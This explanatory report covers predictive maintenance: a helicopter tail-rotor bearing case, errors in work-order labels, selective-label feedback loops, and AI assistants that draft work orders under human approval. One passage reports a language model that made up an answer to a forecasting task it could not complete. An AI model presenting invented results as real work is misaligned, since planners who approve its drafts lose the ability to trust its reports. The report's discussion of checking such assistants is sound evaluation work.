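On 13 June 2022 a Leonardo AW139 helicopter, G-CIMU, returned to Norwich after visiting North Sea rigs. During the daily inspection, maintenance staff noticed a hole worn in the cover over a tail rotor bearing. The bearing fell apart when they removed it. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *AAIB Bulletin 6/2026* (2026) says the helicopter would probably have lost tail rotor control if it had kept flying. A bearing of similar design had failed on an AW169 in Leicester in 2018, and all five people on board died.

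The operator had reviewed the HUMS data as usual and found nothing relevant. The system had 17 vibration sensors and could monitor 60 components, but not this bearing, even though its failure could be catastrophic. One measure of tail rotor vibration was slightly above the fleet average. The manufacturer attributed this to earlier maintenance, which often has this effect.

HUMS also records the position of the pilots' pedals, and these records did contain a sign of the fault, though nobody used them to look for worn bearings. At a steady speed the pedals should stay in roughly the same place, but a badly worn bearing changes how far the pilot has to push them to get the same effect. The AAIB calculated the average pedal position for every flight since January with more than 100 seconds at 145 to 150 knots. The average began to drift around 7 June, about 15 flying hours before the inspection.

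This drift is much like a twin's residual. The AAIB also checked four helicopters without bearing problems. Each had a fairly stable pedal position, but the position differed between helicopters, so a single limit for the whole fleet would have worked poorly.

The drift might not have made a good alert. The AAIB knew what it was looking for, and four healthy helicopters are too few to estimate how often the method would give false alarms. After the G-WNSR accident, Sikorsky found no similar trend in the pedal positions at that helicopter's previous 11 lift-offs. Lift-offs may be harder to compare than steady flight because the wind around a platform changes.

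On a flight between two rigs, G-CIMU's cockpit recorder also picked up a remark from one of the pilots that the pedals seemed a bit strange and that one was further forward than the other. Neither pilot seemed very concerned. An analyst who had both the remark and the pedal data would have found each harder to dismiss.

The maintenance team found the bearing because they inspected the tail even though the software had not flagged a problem. If they had skipped the inspection because there was no alert, the next flight might have crashed like the one in Leicester.

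### Which failures mattered most

Investigators usually list several contributing causes, which makes the causes look equally important. The table sorts the main findings by where in the chain each cause arose.

| | G-WNSR | East Palestine | G-CIMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Detected the fault, but sampled about 2% of cruise | Measured the casing, which heats up late | No vibration sensor for this bearing |
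| Threshold | Exceeded four flying hours before failure | Burning bearing rated low priority | None for pedal position |
| Display | High readings almost invisible | Alert competed with more urgent ones | No alert to display |
| Staffing | No shortage reported | One analyst for the whole network | No shortage reported |
| Procedure | No way to warn the crew away from base | Wait for the next detector | Daily inspection found the damage |

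In the G-WNSR accident, a better display alone would almost certainly have changed the outcome, because the engineers were already looking for a high reading and would have replaced the bearing if they had found one. A lower threshold would have made no difference. Extra staff might not have helped either, since two qualified engineers looked at the chart and the AAIB thinks they reinforced each other's belief in a software fault.

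The helicopter's operator now requires a second licensed engineer to carry out an extra check before a helicopter returns to service. This should catch a forgotten note, but it is less likely to catch a misleading chart unless the second engineer reads the data before hearing what the first one thinks.

At East Palestine, fixing any one of the sensor, the threshold or the procedure could have been enough, but more staff or a clearer screen would not have been. A sensor that showed the true temperature would have triggered the critical alarm at Salem. A much lower threshold for that alarm would have done the same, but would also have caused more unnecessary stops. For G-CIMU, the gap was in the monitoring itself, which no improvement to the display could have fixed.

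The Toledo alarm flood is harder to classify, because a flood can happen even when every sensor is accurate and every threshold is reasonable on its own. Grouping alarms that share a cause would help with floods, but it would not have helped in the other three cases.

Telling workers to pay more attention would not have been enough in any of these cases. The Aberdeen engineer was conscientious, and the AAIB suggests that he forgot the chart partly because he was absorbed in the safety checks. The Atlanta analyst could have been fully alert and still have watched the train continue to the next detector.

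### The warnings that never reach an investigator

Accident reports are poor evidence of how often engineers miss correct warnings. Suppose a fleet's monitoring gives 100 correct warnings, and engineers act on 99 but miss one that leads to an accident. Investigators will study only that one, so every case in their files will involve a missed warning, even though engineers missed only 1% of them.

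The reports also leave out most false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether a worker was right to hesitate. The G-WNSR investigation is a partial exception, because operators around the world then checked the same bearing on their own helicopters. By April 2017 they had reported on 253 helicopters and removed 19 shafts for examination, ten of them because the vibration ratio was above 1.75. Only one of the 19 bearings showed unusual wear, so at most one of the ten vibration alerts came from a visibly deteriorating bearing.

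Removing them was still sensible because a missed fault could kill everyone on board. But an engineer who saw ten such alerts, with at most one worn bearing among them, might reasonably doubt the eleventh. The size of the reading would help, since a ratio of 17 warrants a much faster response than one of 1.8.

Accident investigators rarely examine faults that workers catch in time. The AAIB investigated the fault on G-CIMU because it was already studying failures of similar bearings and thought this one might be related. Normally, such faults appear only in the maintenance records.

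## How workers' records and repairs change what the model learns

A technician closes a work order to tell the planner the job is done. Engineers may later use that record as a training label. If the record is wrong, the next version of the model can repeat the mistake on every similar machine.

One of the studies below followed digital twins in steel production for 18 months. The others examine records from wind farms, paper mills and other sites with ordinary monitoring. Their findings should apply to twins too, since a plant that buys a twin keeps the same technicians and work-order system. But whereas a classifier learns from examples of faults, engineers usually fit a twin to data from a healthy machine, so data from an unrecorded fault can become part of the twin's baseline for normal operation.

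### Where labels come from

The free text on a work order usually holds the most detail. *Using Text Analytics Solutions with Small to Medium Sized Manufacturers* (Brundage and Pavel, 2020) gives examples such as "Hyd leak at saw atachment". One technician wrote "Replaced – Operator could have done this!", which records the technician's opinion of the operator but not what broke. Another reported replacing a seal but added that the saw was still leaking. A program that searched for replaced seals would count that job as a successful repair.

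Fault codes are easier to count because the technician picks one from a menu. In *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders* (2019), Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage describe how the technician recalls the symptoms, then looks through the categories until one fits or time runs out. Users say the long lists make them want to choose "miscellaneous" and type in the details. Familiar faults fit a category quickly, so the ones recorded as "miscellaneous" are probably the unusual ones, for which the model already has the fewest examples.

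Analysts also add notes to the sensor data, for example that a bearing shows moderate vibration at the frequency typical of a damaged outer ring. These notes describe the signals more directly than work orders do. But analysts often write them before anyone has opened the machine, when the damage is only suspected.

Some software lets workers mark an alert as useful or not useful with one click, and the label is available immediately. However, "not useful" could mean that the alert was false, that it repeated an earlier one, or that the crew already knew about the fault.

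### Missing codes, vague entries and wrong dates

Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, used a language model to read 16,316 work orders from 280 wind turbines. About 8% of the orders had no code for the affected system. The model proposed a different type of maintenance for 3,541 orders, such as "inspection" instead of "corrective". Malyi checked a sample of these changes by hand and agreed with 65% of them, which suggests that about 14% of all orders had the wrong type.

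The model could not identify a failure for 21% of the work orders. All of these had descriptions, half of them 20 words or longer. In many, workers had reported an alarm, listed outstanding work or written only "work completed", without stating what anyone had found.

If a repair is recorded under the wrong maintenance type, a faulty part can enter the training data as a healthy example. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of records from a rice-processing plant, where some bearing and belt replacements were labelled "preventive" and comparable jobs were labelled "corrective". A model trained to predict corrective jobs would treat some of those bearings as healthy. One elevator also had three separate work orders that month, but nothing in the records linked them as a recurring problem.

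Wrong dates can do as much damage, because engineers use the date to find the sensor readings that belong to a fault. Suppose they label the five days before each entry as "fault", but a technician writes the entry three days after the repair. Three of the five days then come after the repair, when the machine is healthy, and the model learns to give alerts for healthy readings.

Some dates may be wrong by much more. *Using Unstructured Work Order Data to Improve Maintenance Procedures in Manufacturing* (Brundage, 2018) shows a work order for a faulty tool detector with a start date of 29 January 2016 and a return to service on 29 November. Either the detector was out of service for ten months or someone entered the wrong month. The next order, for worn brakes, gives the resolution only as "Repaired".

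Conte, Bolland and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Quality on Maintenance Work Order Analysis*, argue that such errors are unlikely to be random. They recommend simple checks, such as plotting closing dates by day of the week. If most orders close on the same weekday, the dates probably reflect an office routine rather than when the work was finished. One sample order, for a saw blade, is recorded as closed the day before it was opened.

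More data can average out random errors in repair records, but not systematic ones. If technicians tend to skip the date on urgent repairs, engineers will have trouble matching the most serious faults to their sensor readings, however many years of records they collect.

### Teaching software to read technicians' language

Technical language processing adapts language software to the abbreviations, misspellings and jargon that engineers use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a free tool for this called Nestor. It lists the words that seem most important in a set of work orders and suggests which ones are variants of each other. A person then decides which words mean the same thing, such as "broke", "breoken" and "broken", and whether a word names an item, a problem or a solution.

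Hastings, Sexton and colleagues, in *Agreement Behavior of Isolated Annotators for Maintenance Work-Order Data Mining* (2019), tested whether people agree on these decisions. Six experts worked separately on the same excavator records for about half an hour. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

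The experts' kappa was 0.85 on which words meant the same thing and 0.66 on which category each word belonged to, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. For example, they disagreed on whether to merge "hose" and "line". The category "unknown" caused the most disagreement. These scores are fairly high, but experts can agree on what "replaced bearing" means without knowing whether the bearing was worn.

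Different ways of reading the same records can also give different failure rates. *KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders* (Lutz, Schäfermeier and colleagues, 2023) compared three methods on 3,896 work orders from 40 offshore wind turbines.

| Method | Failures per turbine per year | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Experts label every order | 8.85 | 231 |
| Classifier trained on the experts' labels | 8.21 | 231, then none for new orders |
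| People tag words with Nestor | 6.89 | 28 |

The classifier mislabelled about 15% of individual orders, but its estimate of the failure rate was only 7% below the experts' figure. It counted some routine jobs as failures and some failures as routine jobs, so its errors partly cancelled out. The estimate is accurate enough for a budget, but a model that learns from sensor data has to be trained on records that show which weeks had a fault, because a false fault in one week does not correct for a missed fault in another.

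Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues, in *Labelling of Annotated Condition Monitoring Data Through Technical Language Processing* (2023), tried to link analysts' notes directly to sensor signals. They had 2,385 notes from two Swedish paper mills, but the mills still had the sensor recordings for only 319, all from the last six months. Software grouped the notes by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into two categories, bearing faults and cable or sensor faults. They then trained a second model to distinguish the two categories using the vibration recordings.

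The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 92.6%. The model classified recordings in sets of 50 because many single recordings showed no sign of a fault. The test recordings came from the last day before each note and the training recordings from the few days before that, so both covered the same machines and faults. Part of the score could therefore come from the model identifying the machine rather than its fault.

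Software trained on everyday language has particular trouble with technical terms. In an earlier experiment by Löwenmark, replacing these terms with ordinary words raised a model's labelling score from 88.3% to 94.2%. But the model's task was to reproduce the output of a keyword search, so the score does not measure how often the labels matched real faults.

Larger language models have made labelling maintenance work orders much cheaper. Malyi and colleagues' model processed all 16,316 orders in about seven hours for $369. At the pace of Lutz and colleagues' experts, the same number would have taken about 970 hours, although the two groups labelled different things.

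The model's labels still need checking. In Malyi's sample of 800 orders, the text supported 88% of the specific failures that the model named, but all four labels were acceptable in only 59% of orders. Some errors added details that nobody had observed. In one order, an alarm and an improvement after a replacement were good evidence of a damaged generator bearing, but the model named a particular kind of metal fatigue.

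Raj found that a language model alone was less accurate than hand-written rules on every field. The system therefore uses the model as a second check on the rules. When their results differ, the system moves the entry up the list for a technician to check. The rules identified the failure correctly in 89% of cases, but Raj tested them on 400 artificial work orders, and real ones would probably be harder.

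Software can also fill in missing labels, but in a circular way. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes language models that write a list of failure codes and then assign the codes to alerts based on each alert's description. These codes are useful for sorting alerts, but they should never count as evidence that an alert was right, because the description of a bearing alert contains the word "bearing" whether or not the bearing is damaged.

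### Eighteen months with digital twins in the steel industry

Hassan, Svadling and Björsell (2023), in *Experience from implementing digital twins for maintenance in industrial processes*, compared twins with maintenance records in working steel production. Many of the machines were decades old and had no detailed data sheets, so the team started from general physical equations and estimated the missing values from measurements. They used only data from normal production. In its simplest form, such a twin predicts each reading from the one before it and from the machine's input:

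predicted output = *a* × previous output + *b* × previous input

The team estimated numbers such as *a* and *b* from the data, then looked for differences between predicted and measured values. They compared the twins' detections with the maintenance log across several hundred units over 18 months.

| | Activity in the log | No activity in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Twin detected a deviation | 33 | 1 |
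| Twin detected nothing | 13 | not counted |

By this count, 33 of 34 detections were right, a precision of 97%, and the twins missed 28% of the logged events. But on ten occasions, a twin detected an operator changing the machine's settings, which did not harm the process. Hassan and colleagues say these should count as false alarms, because nothing needed maintenance. Counting them that way lowers the precision to 75%, or to 68% if the ten were among the 33 correct detections.

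In one case, an operator changed two settings on 4 April, and the gap between the twin and the machine widened. The gap jumped further when the operator changed a third setting, then shrank as the operator put the settings back. The twin was working correctly, but no one had updated it with the new settings.

Repairs also changed the machines. In another case, the maintenance team replaced an important component with one that fitted badly and contaminated the process. The gap became large and unstable, and fell only when the team replaced the component again. A worker who assumed that every deviation after a repair was just a side effect would have missed a real fault.

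Staff often logged maintenance late. They recorded planned work afterwards and could take several days to report work done during an emergency stop. Operators also put used tools back into service without recording it, so the team had no complete history of most tools from new to broken. That made it hard to set a threshold, because the deviation at which a tool broke varied between breakdowns.

The log was also a lenient standard for judging the twins, because staff maintained these machines so often that a detection could match an entry by coincidence. If a machine had logged work in one week out of four, a quarter of random detections would match an entry from the same week. A match also doesn't show that the twin detected the problem before the staff did. The study is better evidence of why twins raise unnecessary alerts than of how accurate the twins are.

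Hassan and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with changed settings. Engineers could add the settings to the twin as inputs, which makes it more complex, or prepare a separate twin for each combination. Three settings with five possible values each would require 125 twins, each needing its own data from a healthy machine. Pausing the twin whenever the settings are unusual is simpler, but it leaves the machine unmonitored when it may be under extra stress.

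For repairs, Hassan and colleagues propose linking the twin to the work-order system so that engineers can adjust the twin to the new part. But if the engineers had re-fitted the twin after the bad replacement, it would have learned to treat a contaminated process as normal. They recommend first checking whether the new part's behavior is plausible. One way would be to keep the old twin running for a few days and ask a technician to explain any large difference before approving the update.

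Engineers should rule out a failed sensor before they refit the digital twin. Denno and Kibira (2023) write in *A Human-centered Framework to Update Digital Twins* that telling sensor failure from a change in the machine is a persistent challenge.

### What a repair hides

Even a perfect record can't show what would have happened without the repair. Suppose a system flags ten pumps, technicians replace a bearing in each, and none of the pumps breaks down. All ten alerts look false if the label is "broke down within a month", but right if the label is "part replaced". Perhaps two of the pumps would have failed without the repair, but the work orders don't show which two.

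Plants that count replacements as confirmed faults make their systems look more accurate than they are. If a technician replaces a bearing because of an alert, the replacement is not independent evidence that the alert was right. Malyi and colleagues treat an order to replace a fuse as evidence of what the technician did, but not of the fuse's condition.

A record of removals alone can greatly overstate how many alerts were correct. After the North Sea accident, operators removed ten S-92A shafts for high vibration. At most one had a visibly worn bearing, but the removal record would have shown ten correct alerts.

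Repairs also distort estimates of remaining life. Suppose four bearings fail after an average of 1,000 hours, and technicians replace six others at 800 hours while they still work. Treating all ten as failures gives an average life of 880 hours, which is too short, because the six would have lasted longer. Statisticians call these six lives "censored", meaning that only a minimum is known. If bearings fail at a constant rate, the usual estimate divides the total running time by the number of failures:

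(4 × 1,000 + 6 × 800) / 4 = 2,200 hours

The 2,200-hour estimate assumes that the replaced bearings were no closer to failure than the others. In predictive maintenance, technicians replace a bearing because it seems to be wearing out, so the estimate is probably too long. The true average could be anywhere between the two figures. The plant could narrow the range by letting some parts run until they fail, if they are cheap and their failure is harmless, but it could not do this with a helicopter bearing.

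### How 20% precision becomes 6%

Alerts that nobody inspects cause a larger error. Suppose a system gives 100 alerts, of which 20 are real. The crew has time to inspect 40, chosen at random, and these include 8 of the real faults. Technicians record 6 of the 8 as faults and describe the other 2 too vaguely to count. Somebody then closes all the remaining alerts as false to clear the list.

| | Alerts | Real faults | Recorded as faults |
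|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Not inspected | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 6 |

Measured precision is now 6% instead of 20%, because 14 of the 20 real warnings are labeled "no fault". Vague records account for 2 of the 14, and the other 12 are warnings that nobody checked and that were counted as "no fault". Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases ever get a true label.

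If engineers retrain the model on these labels, it will underestimate the chance of a fault. The crew inspected 40% of the alerts and recorded 75% of the faults it found, so a model that learned the labels perfectly would estimate only 30% of the true chance:

learned chance = 0.4 × 0.75 × true chance = 0.3 × true chance

In the earlier pump example, an inspection was worthwhile when the chance of a fault exceeded 2.5%. The retrained system would still send a typical alert here, because the alert's learned chance of 6% is above that limit. But it would not send an alert with a true chance of 6%, because the learned chance would be only 1.8%. It would suppress every alert with a true chance between 2.5% and about 8.3%, all of which are worth inspecting.

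The next round could be worse if a manager sees the 6% figure and halves the number of inspections. The learned chance would then fall to 15% of the true one, and the system would suppress any alert with a true chance below about 17%. Workers don't inspect machines in response to alerts they never see, so the records would contain less and less evidence that the model is wrong.

Breakdowns can interrupt this loop. Some of the 12 uninspected faults will eventually stop a machine, and engineers can then correct the labels by reviewing the closed alerts. But a technician may fix other faults unknowingly by replacing worn parts during routine servicing, and those labels will stay wrong.

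### Which remedies work

The simplest remedy is to mark uninspected alerts as "unknown" and leave them out when calculating precision. The example shows how much this helps compared with keeping better inspection records.

| Change | Faults recorded | Alerts counted | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| Accurate records of inspections | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| "Unknown" for uninspected alerts | 6 | 40 | 15% |
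| Both | 8 | 40 | 20% |

A campaign to make technicians write better notes would therefore achieve little here until the plant stopped closing uninspected alerts as false.

"Unknown" can be applied too often, though. Malyi reviewed 169 wind turbine orders that the software had labelled "not enough information" and agreed with the label in only 47% of cases. Many of the others contained useful evidence of a fault, or enough information to show that there had been none. Hastings and colleagues' experts also disagreed most about "unknown". A plant could avoid much of this by using separate labels for "not inspected" and "inspected, cause unclear". The work-order system could apply the first automatically whenever there is no inspection on record.

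**Examining removed parts** helps with the 2 faults that technicians found but did not record clearly, and with the healthy parts they replaced because of an alert. Somebody has to tag each part with the alert that led to its removal, then cut it open or measure it. That work is easy to justify for a helicopter bearing but not for a fuse. For cheap parts, a random sample would be enough to estimate how often replacement was necessary.

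**Inspecting machines without alerts** is the only one of these remedies that finds faults the system never flagged, but it can be expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 pumps, 942 had no alert in a given week, and 2 of those had a fault. Inspecting 20 of the 942 at random each week would cost about €520,000 a year and find about two faults, which would save €40,000. Technicians could instead examine machines already open for other work, or check machines quickly during normal rounds. A routine inspection of this kind found the worn bearing on the helicopter G-CIMU.

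**Reweighting** corrects for the fact that technicians don't choose inspections at random. Suppose 40 of the 100 alerts have large residuals and include 16 real faults, while the other 60 include 4. The crew inspects 30 of the large ones and finds 12 faults, then inspects 15 of the small ones and finds 1. Without a correction, precision appears to be 13/45, or 29%. To correct it, engineers count each inspected alert as many times as needed to represent its group:

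12 × (40/30) + 1 × (60/15) = 16 + 4 = 20 faults per 100 alerts

This gives the right answer, but the single fault among the alerts with small residuals counts four times. There was about a 31% chance that the 15 of these alerts the crew inspected would include no faults, and the estimate would then have been 16%. The method fails altogether if the crew never inspects alerts with small residuals, because no inspected alert can represent them. It also fails if technicians choose by something nobody records, such as the sound of the pump. Setting aside a few inspections for randomly chosen alerts helps with both problems.

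Checking a retrained model before use works only if the test labels are more accurate than the training labels. Measured against the original labels for the 100 alerts, a model that never raised an alert would be right 94% of the time, so engineers who tested with those labels would approve it even though it would have missed all 20 faults.

A fairer test uses faults that someone has confirmed by inspecting the part, but eight confirmed faults are too few. A new model that misses one fault in ten would still catch all eight about 43% of the time, compared with about 4% if there were 30. Plants therefore need to keep the sensor data for every confirmed fault. The Swedish paper mills had not kept it for notes older than six months. Engineers can also temporarily run the old and new models side by side and have technicians inspect some of the machines that only the old one flags. If those machines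 have faults, the new model is raising too few alerts.

### The case for and against a feedback button

User feedback could still remove many alerts that waste people's time. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers consider fewer than 20% of alarms from condition-monitoring systems in the process industry informative. Analysts there particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors. A loose cable can cause the same alert every day until somebody fixes it, and a worker could stop the repeats with one click. In the steel study, operators could have explained all ten setting changes at once, but the twins could not infer the reason from the readings.

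Workers also know things that no sensor records, so a worker's dismissal of an alert can be the best label available. A model trained without this knowledge would keep making the same mistakes, and workers who see that their corrections change nothing will probably stop making them.

The danger is that the software may treat every dismissal as proof that there was no fault. Workers also dismiss correct alerts, for instance when they have no time or no spare part. Suppose the system in the 100-alert example silences a type of alert after three dismissals in a row. Since 94 of every 100 alerts end up closed as false, three in a row would happen about 83% of the time. If the alerts are independent, the chance that at least one of the three was real is

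1 − (80/94)³ ≈ 38%

The system would therefore often silence a type of alert that had just been correct. The crew would receive fewer alerts, and people might well say in a survey that they were happier with the system, but neither result would reveal the missed faults.

Asking for a reason would reduce the risk but add a second click. If a worker chose "changed settings", the system could pause the alert until the settings return to normal. For "known fault, waiting for part", it could stop the reminders but keep the label "fault". If a worker chose "not useful" without giving a reason, the system could change how often the alert appears or who receives it, but should leave its label as "unknown" until somebody inspects the machine. Silencing should also expire after a set time, and silenced alerts should remain in the data so that engineers can check how many came before a breakdown.

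## AI assistants, automatic work orders and the rules on human approval

Newer maintenance software can draft a work order after an alert, such as one about a warm bearing. The planner then reads the draft and decides whether to release it, rather than deciding what work to do. A company can also let the software issue routine orders without human approval.

Most of the assistants below worked from fixed rules, classifiers or stored sensor data. One system uses digital twins, but it adjusts factory settings instead of planning repairs. An assistant would receive much the same kind of message from a twin, so these results should carry over to twins fairly well.

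### How software drafts a work order

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* describes an IBM system for chillers, the machines that supply cold water for air conditioning. Once the alerts have failure codes, the system proposes a work order based on how frequent and severe the alerts are, and explains why. It can also group jobs that fall close together. An engineer can ask for any of this in ordinary language. A language model then writes a short program, runs it, reads the result and tries again if necessary.

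The researchers tested the system on 36 requests about real chillers. Two older models completed 72% and 56% of them in the first round of attempts. Most failures were programming errors, such as bad syntax, which leave the planner with no faulty draft to approve. In another test, they removed most of the ready-made analysis functions and asked one model to predict future work orders. It failed with the first two sets of instructions and made up an answer with the most detailed set. Current models are much stronger, so these success rates are out of date, but an invented answer is still harder for a planner to catch than a crash.

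A draft work order can also propose the correct repair when the plant cannot carry it out, such as replacing a pump's seal when there is none in the store. Maldeniya (2026), in *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, advises companies to review separately whether the repair is correct and whether the plant can carry it out, and to show the approver any unresolved constraint. Maldeniya also recommends starting with drafts and automating more only after validating the controls.

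### How well assistants choose a repair

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from alert to repair with 6,690 multiple-choice questions based on 118 rules that engineers wrote for building equipment and other machines. Each question described the conditions that triggered a rule and asked which action fitted them. The best of 29 language models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%.

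This does not show that the model is better at maintenance than the practitioners. The practitioners could not look at the machine, and a program that picked the option worded most like the question scored 53%. The leading models relied little on shared wording, though, and lost only about 2 points when the researchers hid it.

In a variant of the test more relevant to approval, the researchers reversed the comparisons in the conditions, for example from "above" to "below", so that the original repair no longer made sense and the right answer was "none of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original repair 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested answered more than 24% of these questions correctly. Developers have released stronger models since, but a plant could easily run the same check on whichever model it uses.

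Other tests cover the whole job, including finding the data. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants 39 software tools and 99 tasks written by experts, such as estimating an engine's remaining life. The best combination of model and software completed 80.8% of the tasks. Success fell by 21.3 percentage points when assistants had to find the relevant data set themselves. In a plant, an assistant that chose the wrong data set could produce a well-argued work order for the wrong pump. Most failures came from using tools in the wrong order or stopping too early, and fewer from misusing a particular tool.

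*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports a similar weakness on another set of maintenance tasks. The failures were mostly in tasks where an assistant had to count across documents, combine several sources or work out how equipment was connected. A planner would need an assistant to do all three to find out whether a particular seal has failed before and whether the standby pump shares its cooling water.

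A good score on familiar tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on new ones. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared 13 teams' scores for carrying out a public set and a hidden set of maintenance tasks. The correlation was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. Each set had only 11 tasks, so one task moved a score by 9 points and luck must have played a large part. For the same reasons, a vendor's demonstration on a few chosen faults is weak evidence of how an assistant will handle others.

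Tests with the people who would use these assistants are smaller still. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an equipment assistant's answers to six questions. Their ratings can help improve the wording of the answers, but they can't show whether operators would notice a wrong answer.

### When the assistant overrules a better tool

Many assistants pass on a specialised diagnostic model's output along with their own reading of the data. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether this improves the diagnosis. Seven recent language models each diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with a specialised tool's answer.

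| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 65% |
| Language models with the tool's answer | 77% |
| Tool alone | 83% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 93% |

The language models would have done better by copying the tool. They failed to correct themselves in 140 of the 295 cases where they were wrong and the tool was right. They switched to the wrong answer in only 15 of the 99 cases where they were right and the tool was wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer's students also underused a good aid.

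Kim chose a tool that made enough errors to make the comparison informative, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. In practice, the approver should see the specialised tool's diagnosis next to the assistant's. If the screen shows only a fluent summary, the planner can't tell that the two disagreed.

Language models can also build the diagnostic tool. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave AI agents up to two hours to build predictors from 24 public data sets on bearings, batteries, engines and other equipment, then tested the predictors on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. Predictors built by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had 43% less error than a simple baseline, more than twice the reduction achieved by standard automated model-building software. On four of the data sets, only 6 of 30 versions of published methods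 beat its designs.

This could make a separate model for every pump affordable, but about 9% of the best agent's predictors were worse than the baseline. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 pumps would get around 90 bad models. Someone would have to find them using confirmed faults and side-by-side trials, as with any retrained model. Plants that can't send data off site have a harder problem, because one of the two smaller models that could run locally failed to produce a working predictor in 29% of its runs.

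### A factory that retrains its own twins

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains its models without human approval. Its authors work for Liveline Technologies, which makes the system. The system has run in car-parts factories since 2023. Each product has a digital twin that predicts melt temperature, part dimensions and similar outputs. A second model, the control policy, is trained by trial and error on the twin to recommend settings.

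Software checks the models every week and retrains them when performance drops, equipment changes or enough new data arrive. It trains several versions of the digital twin, tests them on past production runs and keeps the best. The software trains new control policies only if that twin passes. Approving every step by hand would be a large job, because there are more than 200 pairs of models and an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per product each quarter.

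The score for a twin depends only on its accuracy. The score for a control policy also includes what Gu and colleagues call operator trust:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process stability − 0.5 × |average difference from operators' settings|

The reward measures how well the policy keeps outputs on target and within limits. Suppose that reward, stability and difference from operators' settings all run from 0 to 1. A policy with reward and stability of 0.9 each and a difference of 0.4 scores 0.25. A policy with reward and stability of 0.7 each and a difference of 0.1 scores 0.30, so the software deploys the less effective policy.

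That can be sensible, since a policy that operators override achieves nothing. But the formula measures how closely a policy matches current practice, and operators may distrust a familiar setting or welcome a new one that somebody has explained. If their habits are poor, the formula helps to preserve them. It also averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so a policy that is 10 degrees above the operators' setting half the time and 10 degrees below it the other half would count as perfect agreement.

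A conventional controller takes over and production continues when an operator overrides the policy, or when the policy fails or recommends a setting outside the permitted range. The controller runs in parallel with the policy at all times and adjusts the settings by a fixed formula, based on the gap between target and measurement.

Gu and colleagues report that operators at one plant overrode 23% of policies when the trust term was switched off, although these policies had passed every accuracy test. The figure comes from 15 policies, but no whole number out of 15 gives 23%. They give no override rate with the term switched on, so the trial does not show how much the term helped. Based on the company's own records, they report no safety incidents and process stability 10% to 25% better than with the conventional controller.

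When an operator rejects a temperature setting, a proven controller takes over within moments. Maintenance has no such fallback, and a worn bearing keeps wearing after a planner rejects the work order for it. A rejected draft work order therefore needs a next step, such as another reading by a set date.

### Sixty drafts an hour

*A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models for Labelling Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2025) recommends against fully automating the labelling of maintenance records and suggests that experts check a language model's labels in batches. It predicts that this would keep accuracy near perfect, which would require the experts to catch nearly every mistake.

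Suppose a planner receives 60 drafted work orders an hour, of which 6 are wrong. If the planner did as well as the students with the detailed display in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment, they would approve about 2 of the wrong drafts and refuse about 5 good ones. If the planner followed wrong advice as often as participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, they would approve about 4 of the 6 wrong drafts.

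Real planners might do worse than the students, because they don't get immediate feedback and have more evidence to gather. Checking a work order can mean reading the pump's history, calling the operator and looking for parts. If that takes five minutes, the planner can properly check only 12 of the 60 drafts in an hour, and 12 chosen at random would include about one of the six mistakes.

It makes more sense to spend the time where a mistake is expensive. A five-minute check costs €5 if the planner's time costs €60 an hour. If 10% of drafts are for unnecessary jobs and a check catches all of these, checking is worthwhile when

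0.1 × cost of the job > €5

The software could issue work orders for jobs under €50 without approval, as long as a wrong job would do no harm beyond its cost. Checking a work order for a €500 inspection would save €50 on average, and checking one for a €5,000 shutdown would save €500, so the planner should check shutdowns first.

A planner who only reviews drafts cannot catch the jobs that the software failed to propose. Suppose the software turns 30 of the 58 weekly pump alerts into drafts and drops the other 28, which include 2 real faults. A planner who judges all 30 drafts correctly will still miss both faults, at a cost of €40,000. Adding a few dropped alerts to the queue each week would give the planner a chance to find such mistakes.

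A high approval rate doesn't show whether checking works, since planners could approve 99% of drafts if the drafts were excellent or if they didn't read them. Maldeniya suggests tracking approval time, manual changes and what technicians find afterwards. A plant could also insert a few drafts it knows are wrong, block them from release and count how many the planners catch.

The software is unlikely to slow down when the planner gets tired. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, reviewed research on measuring workers' fatigue and mental load. They found no publicly documented and validated system that used live measurements to adjust workloads and also let workers respond to the changes. A fixed limit on draft work orders per hour would be cruder, but plants could use it now.

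### What the EU AI Act requires

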